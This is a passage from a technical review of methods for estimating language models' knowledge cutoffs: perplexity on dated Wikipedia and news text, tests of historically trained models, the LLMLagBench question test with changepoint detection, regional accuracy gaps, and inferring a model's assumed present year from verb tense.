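Training on more text, or making more passes over it, helped little. For two of the three models compared, 40 billion tokens of lower-quality pages worked no better than the smaller set of 6 billion. Only one model went through the smaller set about seven times, and it gained nothing from the extra passes. The size of each adjustment to the weights mattered more. The models learned little from small adjustments, and large ones made them lose old answers about as fast as they gained new ones.

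It is less clear how much of the improvement came from learning about particular events. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages that the models could not have seen, because the pages were published after the models' last training text. Five of the six models improved on these questions too, by an average of 0.028, about two thirds of the gain on the main set of recent questions. Newer background knowledge may have made the models better at guessing what happened next.

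Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) ran into a similar problem in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, which tested a Llama model on 100 news events from after its stated cutoff. The model answered 8% of direct questions about the events correctly, and 32% after practice on unrelated questions, with no new information about the events. The practice may have improved its guesses or brought out knowledge from after the stated cutoff. In either case, a higher score on recent questions does not by itself show that a model has learned anything new.

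## Estimating a cutoff from how well the model predicts dated text

A tester can also estimate a model's cutoff without asking it any questions. Training makes a model better at predicting the text it was trained on and text that closely resembles that text. The tester can therefore give the model text from a series of dates, measure how well it predicts each piece, and look for the date when the predictions are best or start to get worse.

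The usual measure is *perplexity*. For a text of N tokens, from x₁ to x_N, it is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

P is the probability the model gave to each actual token, given the tokens before it, and Σ adds up the logarithms for all N tokens. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every actual token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 10 means it did about as well as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

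For example, if a model gives each token in a four-token sentence a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2. If the last token is the name of a new minister, and the model gives it a probability of only 2%, the perplexity is 4.5. But in a 512-token passage, one such token would raise the perplexity by only 0.6%. A new name in an otherwise unchanged article has hardly any effect, so a tester needs many articles.

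### Comparing monthly versions of the same articles

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) used perplexity to estimate effective cutoffs. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.

For each month, they discarded the highest 2.5% and the lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest. This removes oddities such as an article that editors replaced for a month with a link to another page. Raw perplexities are not comparable between unrelated models, so they rescaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1:

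(month's average − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

They took the month that scores 0 as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The rescaling makes the curves easy to compare, but it hides how much each model's averages vary. If one model's averages run from 10.0 to 10.5 and another's from 10.00 to 10.05, both curves fill the whole scale, although the second model's averages barely change from month to month. Cheng and colleagues have released the figures from before the rescaling, so readers can check the size of the variation.

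They also tested the first 256 tokens of 500 New York Times articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. Newspapers publish new articles instead of revising old ones, so for these articles a rise in perplexity is the sign of a cutoff. Perplexity did rise in early 2020 for models whose web text ended that year. The timing probably made the rise easier to see, because the pandemic suddenly filled the news with words and events that no earlier article had mentioned. A cutoff in a quieter year might be harder to see.

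### Where the models' knowledge of Wikipedia was concentrated

The clearest results came from GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, three early open models trained only on the Pile. All three had a marked dip at March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that the Pile includes three times.

The open model RedPajama had its lowest perplexity on text from mid-2019, although its training collection, also called RedPajama, includes a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Falcon-RW best predicted the versions of Wikipedia articles from around January 2020, even though its developers had removed every page on wikipedia.org from its training data.

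To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training data from several collections. For each article, they retrieved the ten closest matches and compared each match with all the article's monthly versions. They counted a match as a copy if changing less than 20% of its characters would turn it into one of those versions, and assigned each copy to the month whose version it most resembled.

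Falcon-RW's training data contained Wikipedia text that other websites had copied. In RedPajama, over 80% of the copies were versions from before 2023, and perplexity was lowest around the time most of these older versions date from. The search probably undercounts copies of the most copied articles because it stopped at ten matches for each article.

A match between two curves could be a coincidence, but the explanation can be tested better with Pythia, because its developers also trained a set of models on a deduplicated Pile, without the two extra copies of Wikipedia. The curves for these models had no sharp minimum, and their lowest month was earlier than March 2020. Removing the extra copies left the older versions from the web with more influence.

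The method works with far fewer than 5,000 articles. Cheng and colleagues got consistent results for RedPajama, LLaMA and OLMo with every number they tried above 50, but the curves became less reliable at 50. Smaller models had bumpier curves than larger ones trained on the same data, though their curves reached their lowest point in the same month.

### Why old versions outnumber new ones

One reason is that a new crawl is full of old text. Cheng and colleagues found that a crawl from 2023 contains many versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. A developer who adds the latest crawl to get newer knowledge therefore adds more old versions too. *TiC-LM* found a related result when training models on successive monthly crawls and measuring perplexity on names alone, to focus on facts instead of style. The models often predicted a given month's Wikipedia text best after training on crawls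 from years later.

The other reason is that deduplication, which should remove repeated text, misses many copies. In Falcon-RW's data, Cheng and colleagues found two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their reference numbers, because an editor had added a reference earlier in the article. In C4, two copies of the article on Natalie Portman differed only in spacing. RedPajama had ten exact copies of the article on Adam Sandler.

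Developers also keep some duplicates on purpose. FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because its developers found that models did worse when trained on text deduplicated across crawls. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that they suspect deduplicating across all crawls may discard a higher proportion of good documents. Pages that people repost, or that stay online for years, tend to be worth reading.

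This practice can leave many duplicates. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted state media articles from FineWeb. Keeping only the latest crawl of each URL cut the English articles from 79 million to 21 million. News articles rarely change after publication, so most of these duplicates repeat the same facts and have little effect on which facts the model gives as current. But each new crawl of an encyclopedia article or a government page listing ministers may add a different version, while the old ones remain in the data.

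More thorough deduplication can also discard updated text. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a collection built by removing near-copies across 99 crawls, keeping one document from each group, and then deliberately repeating selected documents, so the developer controls which text appears most often in training. But if two versions of a page differ only in the name of the minister, a program will treat them as near-copies and may keep the old one. For this reason, *TiC-LM* does not deduplicate across months by default.

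### Stale copies and missing text

Stale copies and right truncation can both make a model's knowledge seem to end early, but they need different corrections. Stale copies are older versions that outnumber newer text also in the training set, while right truncation means the newer text is missing because nobody had written it by the snapshot date.

Suppose a training set has ten copies of a web page listing a country's ministers, nine from before a minister left office and one from after. As before, correcting for completeness would leave the old name far more common than the new one. The developer should instead delete the nine old copies or repeat the new one, as the Pile does with Wikipedia. Deleting the old copies is safe because the new page replaces them, whereas new articles don't replace 10,000 old news articles about the minister.

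In the earlier example of the bridge collapse, deleting outdated pages would not help, because only later collection can supply the engineers' findings.

The two problems overlap a little, because other websites take time to copy a Wikipedia article and crawlers take time to find the copies, so the latest version has fewer copies than it will eventually have. A developer could estimate the shortfall but has little reason to, since the latest version should outweigh the others however many websites copy it.

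The Wikipedia test detects stale copies but can hardly detect truncation, because the test text has the same gaps as the training text. In the March 2020 version of Wikipedia, an article about a February bridge collapse would contain only what people knew by March. A model trained on that version would predict the article well, so the test would give March 2020 as the effective cutoff, even though most of the writing about the collapse came later. The sharp dip for the Pile models is good evidence of which copy of Wikipedia they learned from, but it doesn't show that they know much about events in February 2020.

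The newspaper test has the same weakness with text that people write later. It might detect the collection delay, though, because perplexity could start to rise before the snapshot date if the crawler had missed many of the latest articles.

### Testing with text written long afterwards

To detect truncation, a tester needs text that describes events near the cutoff but was written much later. In the best example, *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model with 983 million parameters on 12,262 books selected as written before 1840. Liu then tested it on a history of imperial China, compiled between 1914 and 1927, that describes the years 1645 to 1911 in order.

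Text about some years may be harder to predict than text about others, so Liu divided the model's average surprisal (the logarithm of its perplexity) by that of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model with no such cutoff. Liu also counted how many of the history's six-character sequences appear in the training text.

| Years described | Surprisal relative to the modern model | Sequences found in the training text |
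|---|---|---|
| 1645–1820 | 0.96 | 17% |
| 1820s | 1.04 | 13% |
| 1830s | 1.10 | 10% |
| 1840s | 1.20 | 9% |
| 1850s | 1.31 | 2–4% |

The model's predictions get worse well before 1840. Most of its material on the period comes from court chronicles that stop in 1820, because officials did not compile the chronicles for the next reign (1821 to 1850) until 1856. An event from 1825 happened 15 years before the cutoff, but its official record was compiled 16 years after the cutoff. If we treat 17% as full coverage, the 1830s were about 60% covered, although shared wording is a crude measure of completeness.

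Liu checked the explanation by training two smaller models, one on the same books and one on those books plus the later court records and some other late books. The two performed almost identically on every decade up to the 1810s, then diverged in the 1820s, when the added records begin. The extra text was 2.7% of the total, but adding it removed about half of the rise in surprisal after 1840.

Liu found a similar decline in the model's accuracy on questions about people. Given a person's name and four possible courtesy names (a second name that educated men took as adults), the model ranked the right one first 82% of the time for people who died before 1800. This fell to 43% for 40 people born between 1760 and 1800, where guessing would give 25%. Liu attributes the decline to biographies being written after the fact, though the second group is small. Adding the later court records did not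 change the smaller models' scores for people born after 1840, probably because such records seldom include courtesy names.

However, a gradual rise in surprisal is not enough to establish a model's cutoff. Another Chinese model, SikuGPT2, also did worse on events from the 1820s onward, but it has no known cutoff because its developers started from a model of modern Chinese and trained it further on an imperial library first completed in 1782. Liu also found that models trained on older Chinese text do somewhat worse on late events even when their training data doesn't stop in 1840.

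Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used shorter test passages in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained a model on English text from 1700 to 1913 and measured how well it predicted one-line descriptions of 2,344 events, taken from Wikipedia's timelines of the last four centuries. Surprisal for this model and others like it began to rise around their cutoffs, in some cases slightly before, while a modern Llama model's stayed flat. Truncation would produce an early rise. But Luo and colleagues averaged the results by decade, and the 1910s average includes the First World War, so the method can't show what happens in the last months before a cutoff.

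A developer could run a similar test on a current model. For example, the developer could take Wikipedia's articles about events from the last year before the snapshot, as they stand two years later, and sort them by event date instead of version date. A much newer model could serve as the reference, as Qwen did for Liu. A steady rise in surprisal over the final months, after allowing for stale copies, would be evidence of thin coverage. The results would come two years too late to help that model's users, but they could show how far before the snapshot date to set the next model's reliable cutoff.

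### How far to trust the lowest month

The Wikipedia method has given even earlier dates for some newer models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) repeated it on five models with a training data cutoff of December 2023.

| Model | Month of lowest perplexity | Months before the training data cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | October 2018 | 62 |
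| OLMo2-7B | September 2018 | 63 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | November 2020 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | May 2019 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | May 2019 | 55 |

Across these and eight older models, the month with the lowest perplexity missed the training data cutoff by an average of 2.7 years, whereas a test based on verb tense came within a year. Perplexity is therefore a poor way to recover a training data cutoff, but Cheng and colleagues designed the method to estimate the effective cutoff, which they describe as the date where a model's knowledge is "most concentrated". A model's knowledge can extend well beyond that date. RedPajama's training data includes all of Wikipedia as of March 2023, so a minimum in 2019 doesn't mean the model knows nothing about 2022.

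The minimum can also be so flat that the exact month means little. Falcon-RW's perplexity was low from late 2019 to early 2021. The two Llama 3.2 models were released together, but their lowest months are 18 months apart, which probably reflects a shallow curve more than a difference in knowledge. Cheng and colleagues advise reading the result as a spread of dates. The result also applies only to the source tested. Wikipedia's most edited articles are probably among its most copied, so a model's knowledge of obscure articles could be centred on a different date.

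Confirming the cause of an early minimum requires the training data. Cheng and colleagues could check which versions of an article were in the training data for the OLMo models because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes it. They also tested Mistral, Llama 2 and Gemma, whose developers have not released their training data. Llama 2 and Mistral had much earlier effective cutoffs than Gemma, whose knowledge of Wikipedia centred on roughly 2021. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marone says that the team could not verify those results as it could for OLMo.

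The method also requires the probability of every token in a text that the tester supplies. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model with public weights, but commercial services generally don't provide them. For models available only through those services, testers have to ask about dated events and grade the answers, as *LLMLagBench* (2025) does.

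## Estimating a cutoff from answers about dated events

A tester can estimate a model's cutoff by asking it about events from each month and finding the month at which its scores fall. This measures whether the model knows what happened, which is what users care about. But a wrong answer doesn't always mean that the model lacks the knowledge, and a right answer can be a guess.

### How LLMLagBench works

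In November 2025, Piotr Pęzik and colleagues at the University of Lodz released *LLMLagBench*, a set of 1,713 questions about news from January 2021 to October 2025, or about seven a week. They sampled some 80,000 news items and grouped them into stories. On average, ten outlets had reported each story they selected. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 8,400 candidate questions. The researchers checked these by hand and kept those whose answers nobody could have known in advance. For example, they kept a question about when the actor Adan Canto died and rejected one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. They keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

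The instructions tell each model to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. DeepSeek-V3 then compares the answer with a reference answer and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human graders.

These questions come from news published at the time, so they mostly cover facts in the earliest documents about each event. A test of what engineers later found about a bridge collapse, for example, would probably give the same model an earlier effective cutoff.

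### Finding the drops

To turn the scores into dates, Pęzik and colleagues put them in order of event date and used an algorithm called PELT, which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011) presented in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*. It divides the sequence into segments and chooses the division with the lowest value of

C(segment 1) + C(segment 2) + … + C(segment m + 1) + β × m

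C measures how badly a single average fits the scores in a segment, m is the number of changes, and β is the penalty for each change. Without the penalty, the best division would put every score in its own segment, because a single score always fits its own average perfectly.

Suppose a model's average scores over six months are 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 0.1, 0 and 0.2, and C is the sum of the squared distances from the segment's average. With one segment, the average is 0.8 and C is 2.98. Splitting the sequence after the third month gives averages of 1.5 and 0.1 and reduces the sum of C over the segments to 0.04. If β, the penalty for each change, is 0.5, the total with one change is 0.54, which is below 2.98. A second change could reduce the sum of C by at most 0.04 but would add 0.5 in penalty, so the algorithm stops at one.

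PELT finds the best division without trying every possible one. It works through the data in order and stores B(s), the lowest total cost for the data up to each point s. If the last change came at t, the cost up to s is B(t) + C(t + 1 to s) + β. Once B(t) + C(t + 1 to s) is at least B(s), t can't be the best last change for any later point, so the algorithm drops it, which makes the search fast.

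The result depends on β, since a lower penalty gives more changes. Pęzik and colleagues do not report the penalty they used.

### What the scores showed

xAI's Grok-4 averaged about 1.7 points from the start of 2021 until late 2024, and its scores then fell in two steps, in November 2024 and January 2025. xAI declares a cutoff of November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, then 0.93 until December 2024, then 0.05. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff.

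Pęzik and colleagues also asked each model for its own cutoff.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
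| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 |

The cutoff dates that models give for themselves are a poor guide. Of the 34 models with a measured drop, about 20 gave a date earlier than their last drop and nine gave a later one. GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, two years before its last drop. That is the cutoff OpenAI declared for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model behind ChatGPT. Models from Google, Amazon and OpenChat also answered September or October 2021, perhaps because they learned the date from text about ChatGPT or generated by it. All four Llama models gave exactly the date Meta declares, so Meta probably trained them to give it.

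The two Gemma models share a declared cutoff, as do the two Llama 3.1 models, but in both pairs the smaller model's last drop came earlier. We would expect this if larger models need fewer documents to learn a fact. The evidence is weaker for Gemma 3 4B, because it averaged only 0.36 before its drop and 0.14 after it.

If a model knows very little, its scores have no drop to detect. PELT found no change in the scores of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which averaged 0.04 and refused 87% of the questions. Luo and colleagues, who asked their historical models for the years of 1,744 events, likewise point out that a model's failure to answer questions about events after a cutoff is informative only if it can answer questions about earlier events.

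### Refusals and guesses

Refusals can hide knowledge, and guesses can imitate it. If k is the probability that a model knows an answer, the probability that it answers correctly is

k × (1 − r₁) + (1 − k) × (1 − r₀) × g

where r₁ is how often it refuses when it knows the answer, r₀ is how often it refuses when it doesn't, and g is the chance that a guess is right.

Suppose one model knows 80% of the answers for a given month, but its developer has taught it that its knowledge ends earlier, so it refuses 90% of the questions it could answer and nearly all the others. A second model knows nothing about that month, but it attempts 80% of the questions and guesses correctly one time in ten. Both models get about 8% of the questions right.

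*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing about any events from November 2023 onward. But when its instructions gave November 2023 as the end of its knowledge, it gave information about that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, which was not announced until 8 November.

Grok-4's refusals rose from 6.5% of questions to 77% as its scores fell. Pęzik and colleagues infer that its training data ends close to where the refusals start. That is plausible, but the refusals also make it hard to tell how much the model knows about early 2025.

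A date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, can also cause refusals. In *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), one model refused a question "as my knowledge stopped in 1963". The effect nearly disappeared with plausible dates. But automatic scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so the paper recommends reporting refusal rates next to accuracy. A tester who dates the system prompt should also use the same date for every model.

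Some of the questions in *LLMLagBench* are easy to guess. One asks who won a tennis semi-final between two named players, so a model that doesn't know the result has a 50% chance of being right. The grading can also be too generous. If a model is asked when George Foreman died and answers that he is still alive, the judge may give it points.

Pęzik and colleagues tested how much this matters on a Polish model built by further training a Mistral model. On 252 questions about events after its cutoff, the Polish model got full marks on 7.9% and one point on 10.7%, for an average score of about 0.27. The original Mistral model attempted only 15 questions about 2025 and got them all wrong. A score of 0.27 can therefore come from guessing alone.

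This makes GPT-OSS-120B's average of 0.19 after September 2023 hard to interpret. On the *LLMLagBench* website, which has monthly results, the model scores 0.24 for 2024 and 0.11 for 2025. It should guess about equally well in both years, so it probably knew a little about 2024.

A tester can measure each model's guessing rate by asking about events after its release, which it can't know about. Knowledge that a model has but doesn't show in its answers is harder to measure. Requiring an answer reveals some of it but also produces more guesses, and hints can give the answer away, as Phan and Nguyen found with the Vietnamese reform.

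### A drop that eleven models share

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that early drops, such as Claude Sonnet 4's in February 2023, may mark phases of training. On this reading, Anthropic first trained the model on text up to early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of later text.

But their results make this unlikely as a general explanation. Of the 35 models they tested, 11 had their first drop on 19 or 26 February 2023. These models came from nine developers: Anthropic, Moonshot, Mistral, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, AI21 and Cohere. Nine companies probably didn't end a phase of training at the same point by chance. A shared cause is more likely, although Pęzik and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

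Late writing can't explain the shared date either, because a drop caused by thin coverage should come a similar length of time before each model's cutoff. Llama 3.3 70B and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both had their first drop on 26 February 2023, but their last drops were in September 2023 and January 2025, respectively.

The questions are probably part of the cause. Most models also did badly on questions from August 2021. Grok-4, for example, scored 1.77 in July, 1.36 in August and 1.79 in September, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.34, 0.79 and 1.39. It is unlikely that so many developers left out text about the same month, so the August questions were probably harder. There was a similar dip in March 2023, when Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 1.71 to 1.11 and then recovered to 1.43. Grok-4 and DeepSeek R1 also dipped that month and recovered, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models tested,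 hardly dipped.

When a model's scores decline slowly over two years, a month of unusually hard questions can determine where PELT places a change. PELT can only fit steps, so it has to start the lower segment somewhere, and starting it just before that month gives the best fit.

The questions are probably not the whole cause, because not every model's score fell. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 1.38 for 2022 and 0.46 for 2023, while GPT-5 averaged 1.77 and 1.76. The questions therefore can't have become much harder overall, although the score of a model near the top of the scale is not very sensitive to difficulty. Developers may have relied on the same public web collections, which would give their models a kind of shared training boundary, a date after which they all had less text.

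For Claude Sonnet 4, refusals account for the whole drop in average score in February 2023. The model refused 28.7% of questions before the drop and 46.8% after it. If refusals score zero, its average on the questions it attempted was 1.25 / 0.713 = 1.75 before the drop and 0.93 / 0.532 = 1.75 after it. It may have had less information about the later events and refused for that reason, or it may have been more likely to refuse questions with recent dates.

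The monthly scores also show a dip and recovery that the step hides. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell to 0.54 in April 2024, its self-reported cutoff, and then recovered to 1.21 in November. Neither a single end to the training data nor steadily thinner coverage would produce that recovery.

A tester could correct for hard questions by using models with much later cutoffs as a reference. Several developers now have models whose stated cutoffs are in 2026, months after the last question. These models' average score on each question would measure its difficulty, and the tester could then look for where an older model's score drops relative to that average.

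### Steps and gradual declines

PELT, a changepoint detection algorithm, suits *LLMLagBench* well if a model's knowledge stops abruptly. If the training data contains little about the last months before the cutoff, because much of the writing about events appears later, we should expect the model's accuracy to decline gradually instead.

Suppose a model scores 1.6 for three months, then 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, then 0 for three months. If fit is measured by squared distances and the penalty β is 0.5, the best fit has one change, placed equally well after the fourth or the fifth month. If β is 0.4, it has two. The number of "partial cutoffs" therefore depends on the penalty, and nothing happened to the model on any of these dates. The decline began after the third month and ended after the sixth.

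The website has results for models released as late as December 2025, including both kinds of ending. OpenAI declares a cutoff of 30 September 2024 for GPT-5, and Google declares January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro. The website lists August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Month of the events | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1.86 | 1.89 | 1.29 |
| June 2024 | 1.46 | 1.79 | 1.32 |
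| July 2024 | 0.91 | 1.69 | 1.49 |
| August 2024 | 0.89 | 1.82 | 1.32 |
| September 2024 | 0.51 | 1.83 | 1.40 |
| October 2024 | 0.36 | 1.71 | 1.43 |
| November 2024 | 0.29 | 1.57 | 1.61 |
| December 2024 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 1.50 |
| January 2025 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 1.09 |
| February 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| March 2025 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.21 |
| April 2025 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.46 |
| May 2025 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.14 |

If a model's knowledge stopped on a single day, at most one monthly average would lie between the level before that day and the level after it. Gemini 3 Pro comes close to this pattern, with most of the drop in its average occurring in December 2024. GPT-5's average fell over about half a year, and PELT split this decline into two changes, in June and October 2024. Claude Opus 4.5's average began to fall in January 2025 and was close to zero by May, three months before the date on the website.

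With about 30 questions a month, these averages are noisy. If a model gets full marks on half the questions and nothing on the rest, the margin of error is about 0.36 points either way. The difference between GPT-5's scores for September and October could therefore be noise, but the fall in its score from 1.86 to 0.03 over seven months is far too large and steady to be.

A better model of the scores would start from how much text the training set contains. If the training text ends on date T, an event on date t that will eventually have v documents has v × F(T − t) of them in the training set, where F is completeness as before. The probability that the model knows the answer is then

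k(t) = R(v × F(T − t)) for events up to T, and 0 afterwards

The curve R relates recall to the number of documents. Putting k(t) into the formula for refusals and guesses gives the expected share of correct answers.

We can see what this predicts by using the earlier invented recall curve, which reaches 50% at 250 documents, and some invented values for completeness.

| Age on the date the text ends | Completeness | Recall, 400 eventual documents | Recall, 4,000 eventual documents |
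|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 90% | 81% | over 99% |
| 12 months | 75% | 67% | over 99% |
| 6 months | 60% | 46% | over 99% |
| 3 months | 45% | 21% | over 99% |
| 1 month | 25% | 2% | over 99% |

Recall of the smaller event declines over the last year or more of the training text, while recall of the larger one stays high until the text ends. The same training set can therefore produce a gradual decline or a sudden drop, depending on which events the tester asks about. The stories in *LLMLagBench* are fairly prominent, so knowledge of minor events probably fades earlier than the test suggests. The formula is also consistent with Gemini 3 Pro's sudden drop, if that model needs few enough documents to learn the news in the test.

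Statisticians have methods for changes that are not steps. *cpop* (2022) fits straight lines that join end to end and estimates where the slope changes. Taking the differences between neighbouring months turns a change of slope into a step, but noise in the differences can make that step almost impossible for a step-finding algorithm to detect. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) describes a method by Vogt and Dette that estimates when a flat curve starts to bend smoothly. For a language model, that date would be a reasonable candidate for the reliable cutoff.

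Sorting the questions by the prominence of the event is the best way to tell a sudden drop in scores from a gradual decline caused by thin coverage. Scores for minor and major events should fall together if knowledge stops on one day, but scores for minor events should fall first if coverage is thin. The tester needs a measure of prominence that doesn't depend on how recent the event is, such as the number of documents written within two years of it. The tester also needs far more than seven questions a week for the last year before the cutoff.

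A developer could run a stronger test by training the same model on two collections that end six months apart. The whole decline should move by about six months if thin coverage causes it, but stay on the same calendar dates if hard questions do.

### When the cutoff and the delays cannot be separated

Even a perfect set of scores may not be enough to determine T. Suppose one model's training text ends on 30 September, and the collection contains 25% of the documents about events that are a month old. Another model's text ends on 31 December, but no document enters the collection until at least three months after the event, and the collection contains 25% of the documents about events that are four months old. Both training sets contain a quarter of the documents about the events of late August and nothing about October, so a tester would get the same scores from both models.

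If T is s months later and every delay is s months longer, F(T − t) stays the same for every event. We can therefore use the scores to infer how much the training set contains about each date, but not whether it contains little because the text ended early or because documents arrived late.

Event size poses a similar problem. If every event had twice as many documents, and the model needed twice as many to learn a fact, recall would be the same. So a tester who knows only how the events rank by size can't work out the actual completeness.

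If document counts and the recall curve are known, events of different sizes can be used to estimate points on the delay curve. In the example, recall reaches 50% at 250 documents, which is 62.5% of the eventual total for an event with 400 documents, 31% for one with 800, and 6% for one with 4,000. The dates at which recall of each group falls below 50% therefore give three points on the delay curve, although T has to be obtained separately.

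A tester can take T from the developer's own collection dates, or estimate F from dated text, as described earlier, and leave only T to find. A third option is to ask about facts that people publish within hours, so that delays hardly matter. CutoffBench, another public test, comes close to this. Pęzik and colleagues report that it uses sports results and financial data, marks each answer right or wrong, and looks for a single threshold. A tester could also compare match results with other news on the same model. If the model answers correctly about matches up to September but its accuracy on other news starts to fall in May, the delay in writing about events is a likely cause. But news and match results may also come from sources with different snapshot dates, and a mixture of end dates also produces a gradual decline.

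Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to date models' knowledge using 18 facts that change on a regular schedule, such as the latest holder of an office or championship. They found no clean boundary. Some answers were current and others were years out of date, and the models also refused to answer some questions and invented answers to others.

### Differences between regions and languages

About two thirds of the questions in *LLMLagBench* come from four British news outlets, and the rest from American ones. A cutoff measured with these questions may not apply to events in Ethiopia or Indonesia.

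In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on events from 2015 to April 2025, covering 22 countries plus a category for world events. They took the events from Wikipedia's yearly summaries and had DeepSeek-V3 write questions from the sources cited there. Including translations into local languages, there were 23,446 questions in 13 languages. The model that graded the answers agreed with a human on 88.5% of a sample of 200.

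For 12 of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 41 points. Much of this difference was unrelated to cutoffs, because nine countries still had gaps of 20 points or more on events before 2023, which all nine models' training data should cover. Accuracy on these earlier events was higher for countries with larger economies (rank correlation 0.73) but was only weakly related to population.

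If the gaps arise because the training data has fewer documents about some countries, then under the gradual model, knowledge of those countries should also fade earlier. *TiEBe* has too few questions to check this. For the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it has 6 questions on 2018 to 2020 and 34 on 2021 and 2022, including translations. A tester would need hundreds of questions on the last two years before a cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues plan versions of their test for individual countries, starting with Poland.

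*TiEBe* also separates the effect of a later cutoff from that of better knowledge of earlier events. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o overall but only 2 points higher on events before 2023. Most of its advantage therefore came from its cutoff, which is nine months later than GPT-4o's.

Translating the questions affected accuracy less than the choice of country did. In 10 of 16 countries, average accuracy differed by less than 3 points between English and the local language. Accuracy fell sharply in Amharic (Ethiopia) and Tok Pisin (Papua New Guinea).

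Refusals complicate these comparisons too. The Chinese model Qwen2-72B lost the most accuracy outside English, largely because it refused more often. The Brazilian model Sabiá-3 refused unusually many questions, even about events well before its stated cutoff. If a model's refusals start at an earlier event date in Hindi than in English, a tester could easily conclude that its Hindi training data ends earlier, even if the model learned about the events from English text and would answer the same questions in English.

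## Which year a model takes to be the present

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, but people keep using it for months or years. Unless given the date, the model has to guess it from what it learned in training, and the guess could be too early because the training data covers the most recent months thinly. Van Adrichem and colleagues found no clean boundary when they asked about recurring facts. They also estimated which year a model takes to be the present from the verb tenses it uses and from its answer when asked what year it is. These two estimates can differ by many years for the same model.

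### Reading the year from verb tense

The tense test gives a model a phrase such as "In 1960 there" and measures the probability of each possible next word. The next word should usually be "was" or "were" for a past year and "will" for a future one, or perhaps "is" or "are", since "In 2025 there is" can begin a sentence about an election later that year. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated this for every year from 1950 to 2050. They defined the model's present as the first year in which "is", "are" and "will" together were more likely than "was" and "were" together. On average, these five words accounted for over 90% of the probability in every model tested.

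They ran the test on 13 base models, meaning models before post-training. In a second version they added a month to the phrase.

| Model | Training data cutoff | Year from tense | Month from tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B and 1.4B | September 2020 | 2020 | January 2021 |
| Pythia-6.9B | September 2020 | 2019 | July 2020 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 |
| GPT-J-6B | September 2020 | 2019 | November 2020 |
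| Falcon-RW-7B | January or February 2023 | 2021 | May 2022 |
| OLMo-7B | February or March 2023 | 2022 | January 2023 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | 2021 | January 2023 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | 2023 | January 2024 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | 2024 | January 2029 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 3.2-3B and 3.1-8B | December 2023 | 2022 | April 2023 |

The year estimated from tense differed from the year of the training data cutoff by 0.85 years on average. The month of lowest perplexity, which Cheng and colleagues meant as a measure of the effective cutoff, differed from it by an average of 2.71 years.

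The monthly version's estimates were off by 0.75 years on average, but more than half of that error comes from OLMo2-7B, whose estimate was five years late. Without that model, the average error is under five months.

The result doesn't depend on one phrase. Six other wordings gave a similar switch from past to present, and so did sentences with the verb before the year, such as "The economy was strong in 2022".

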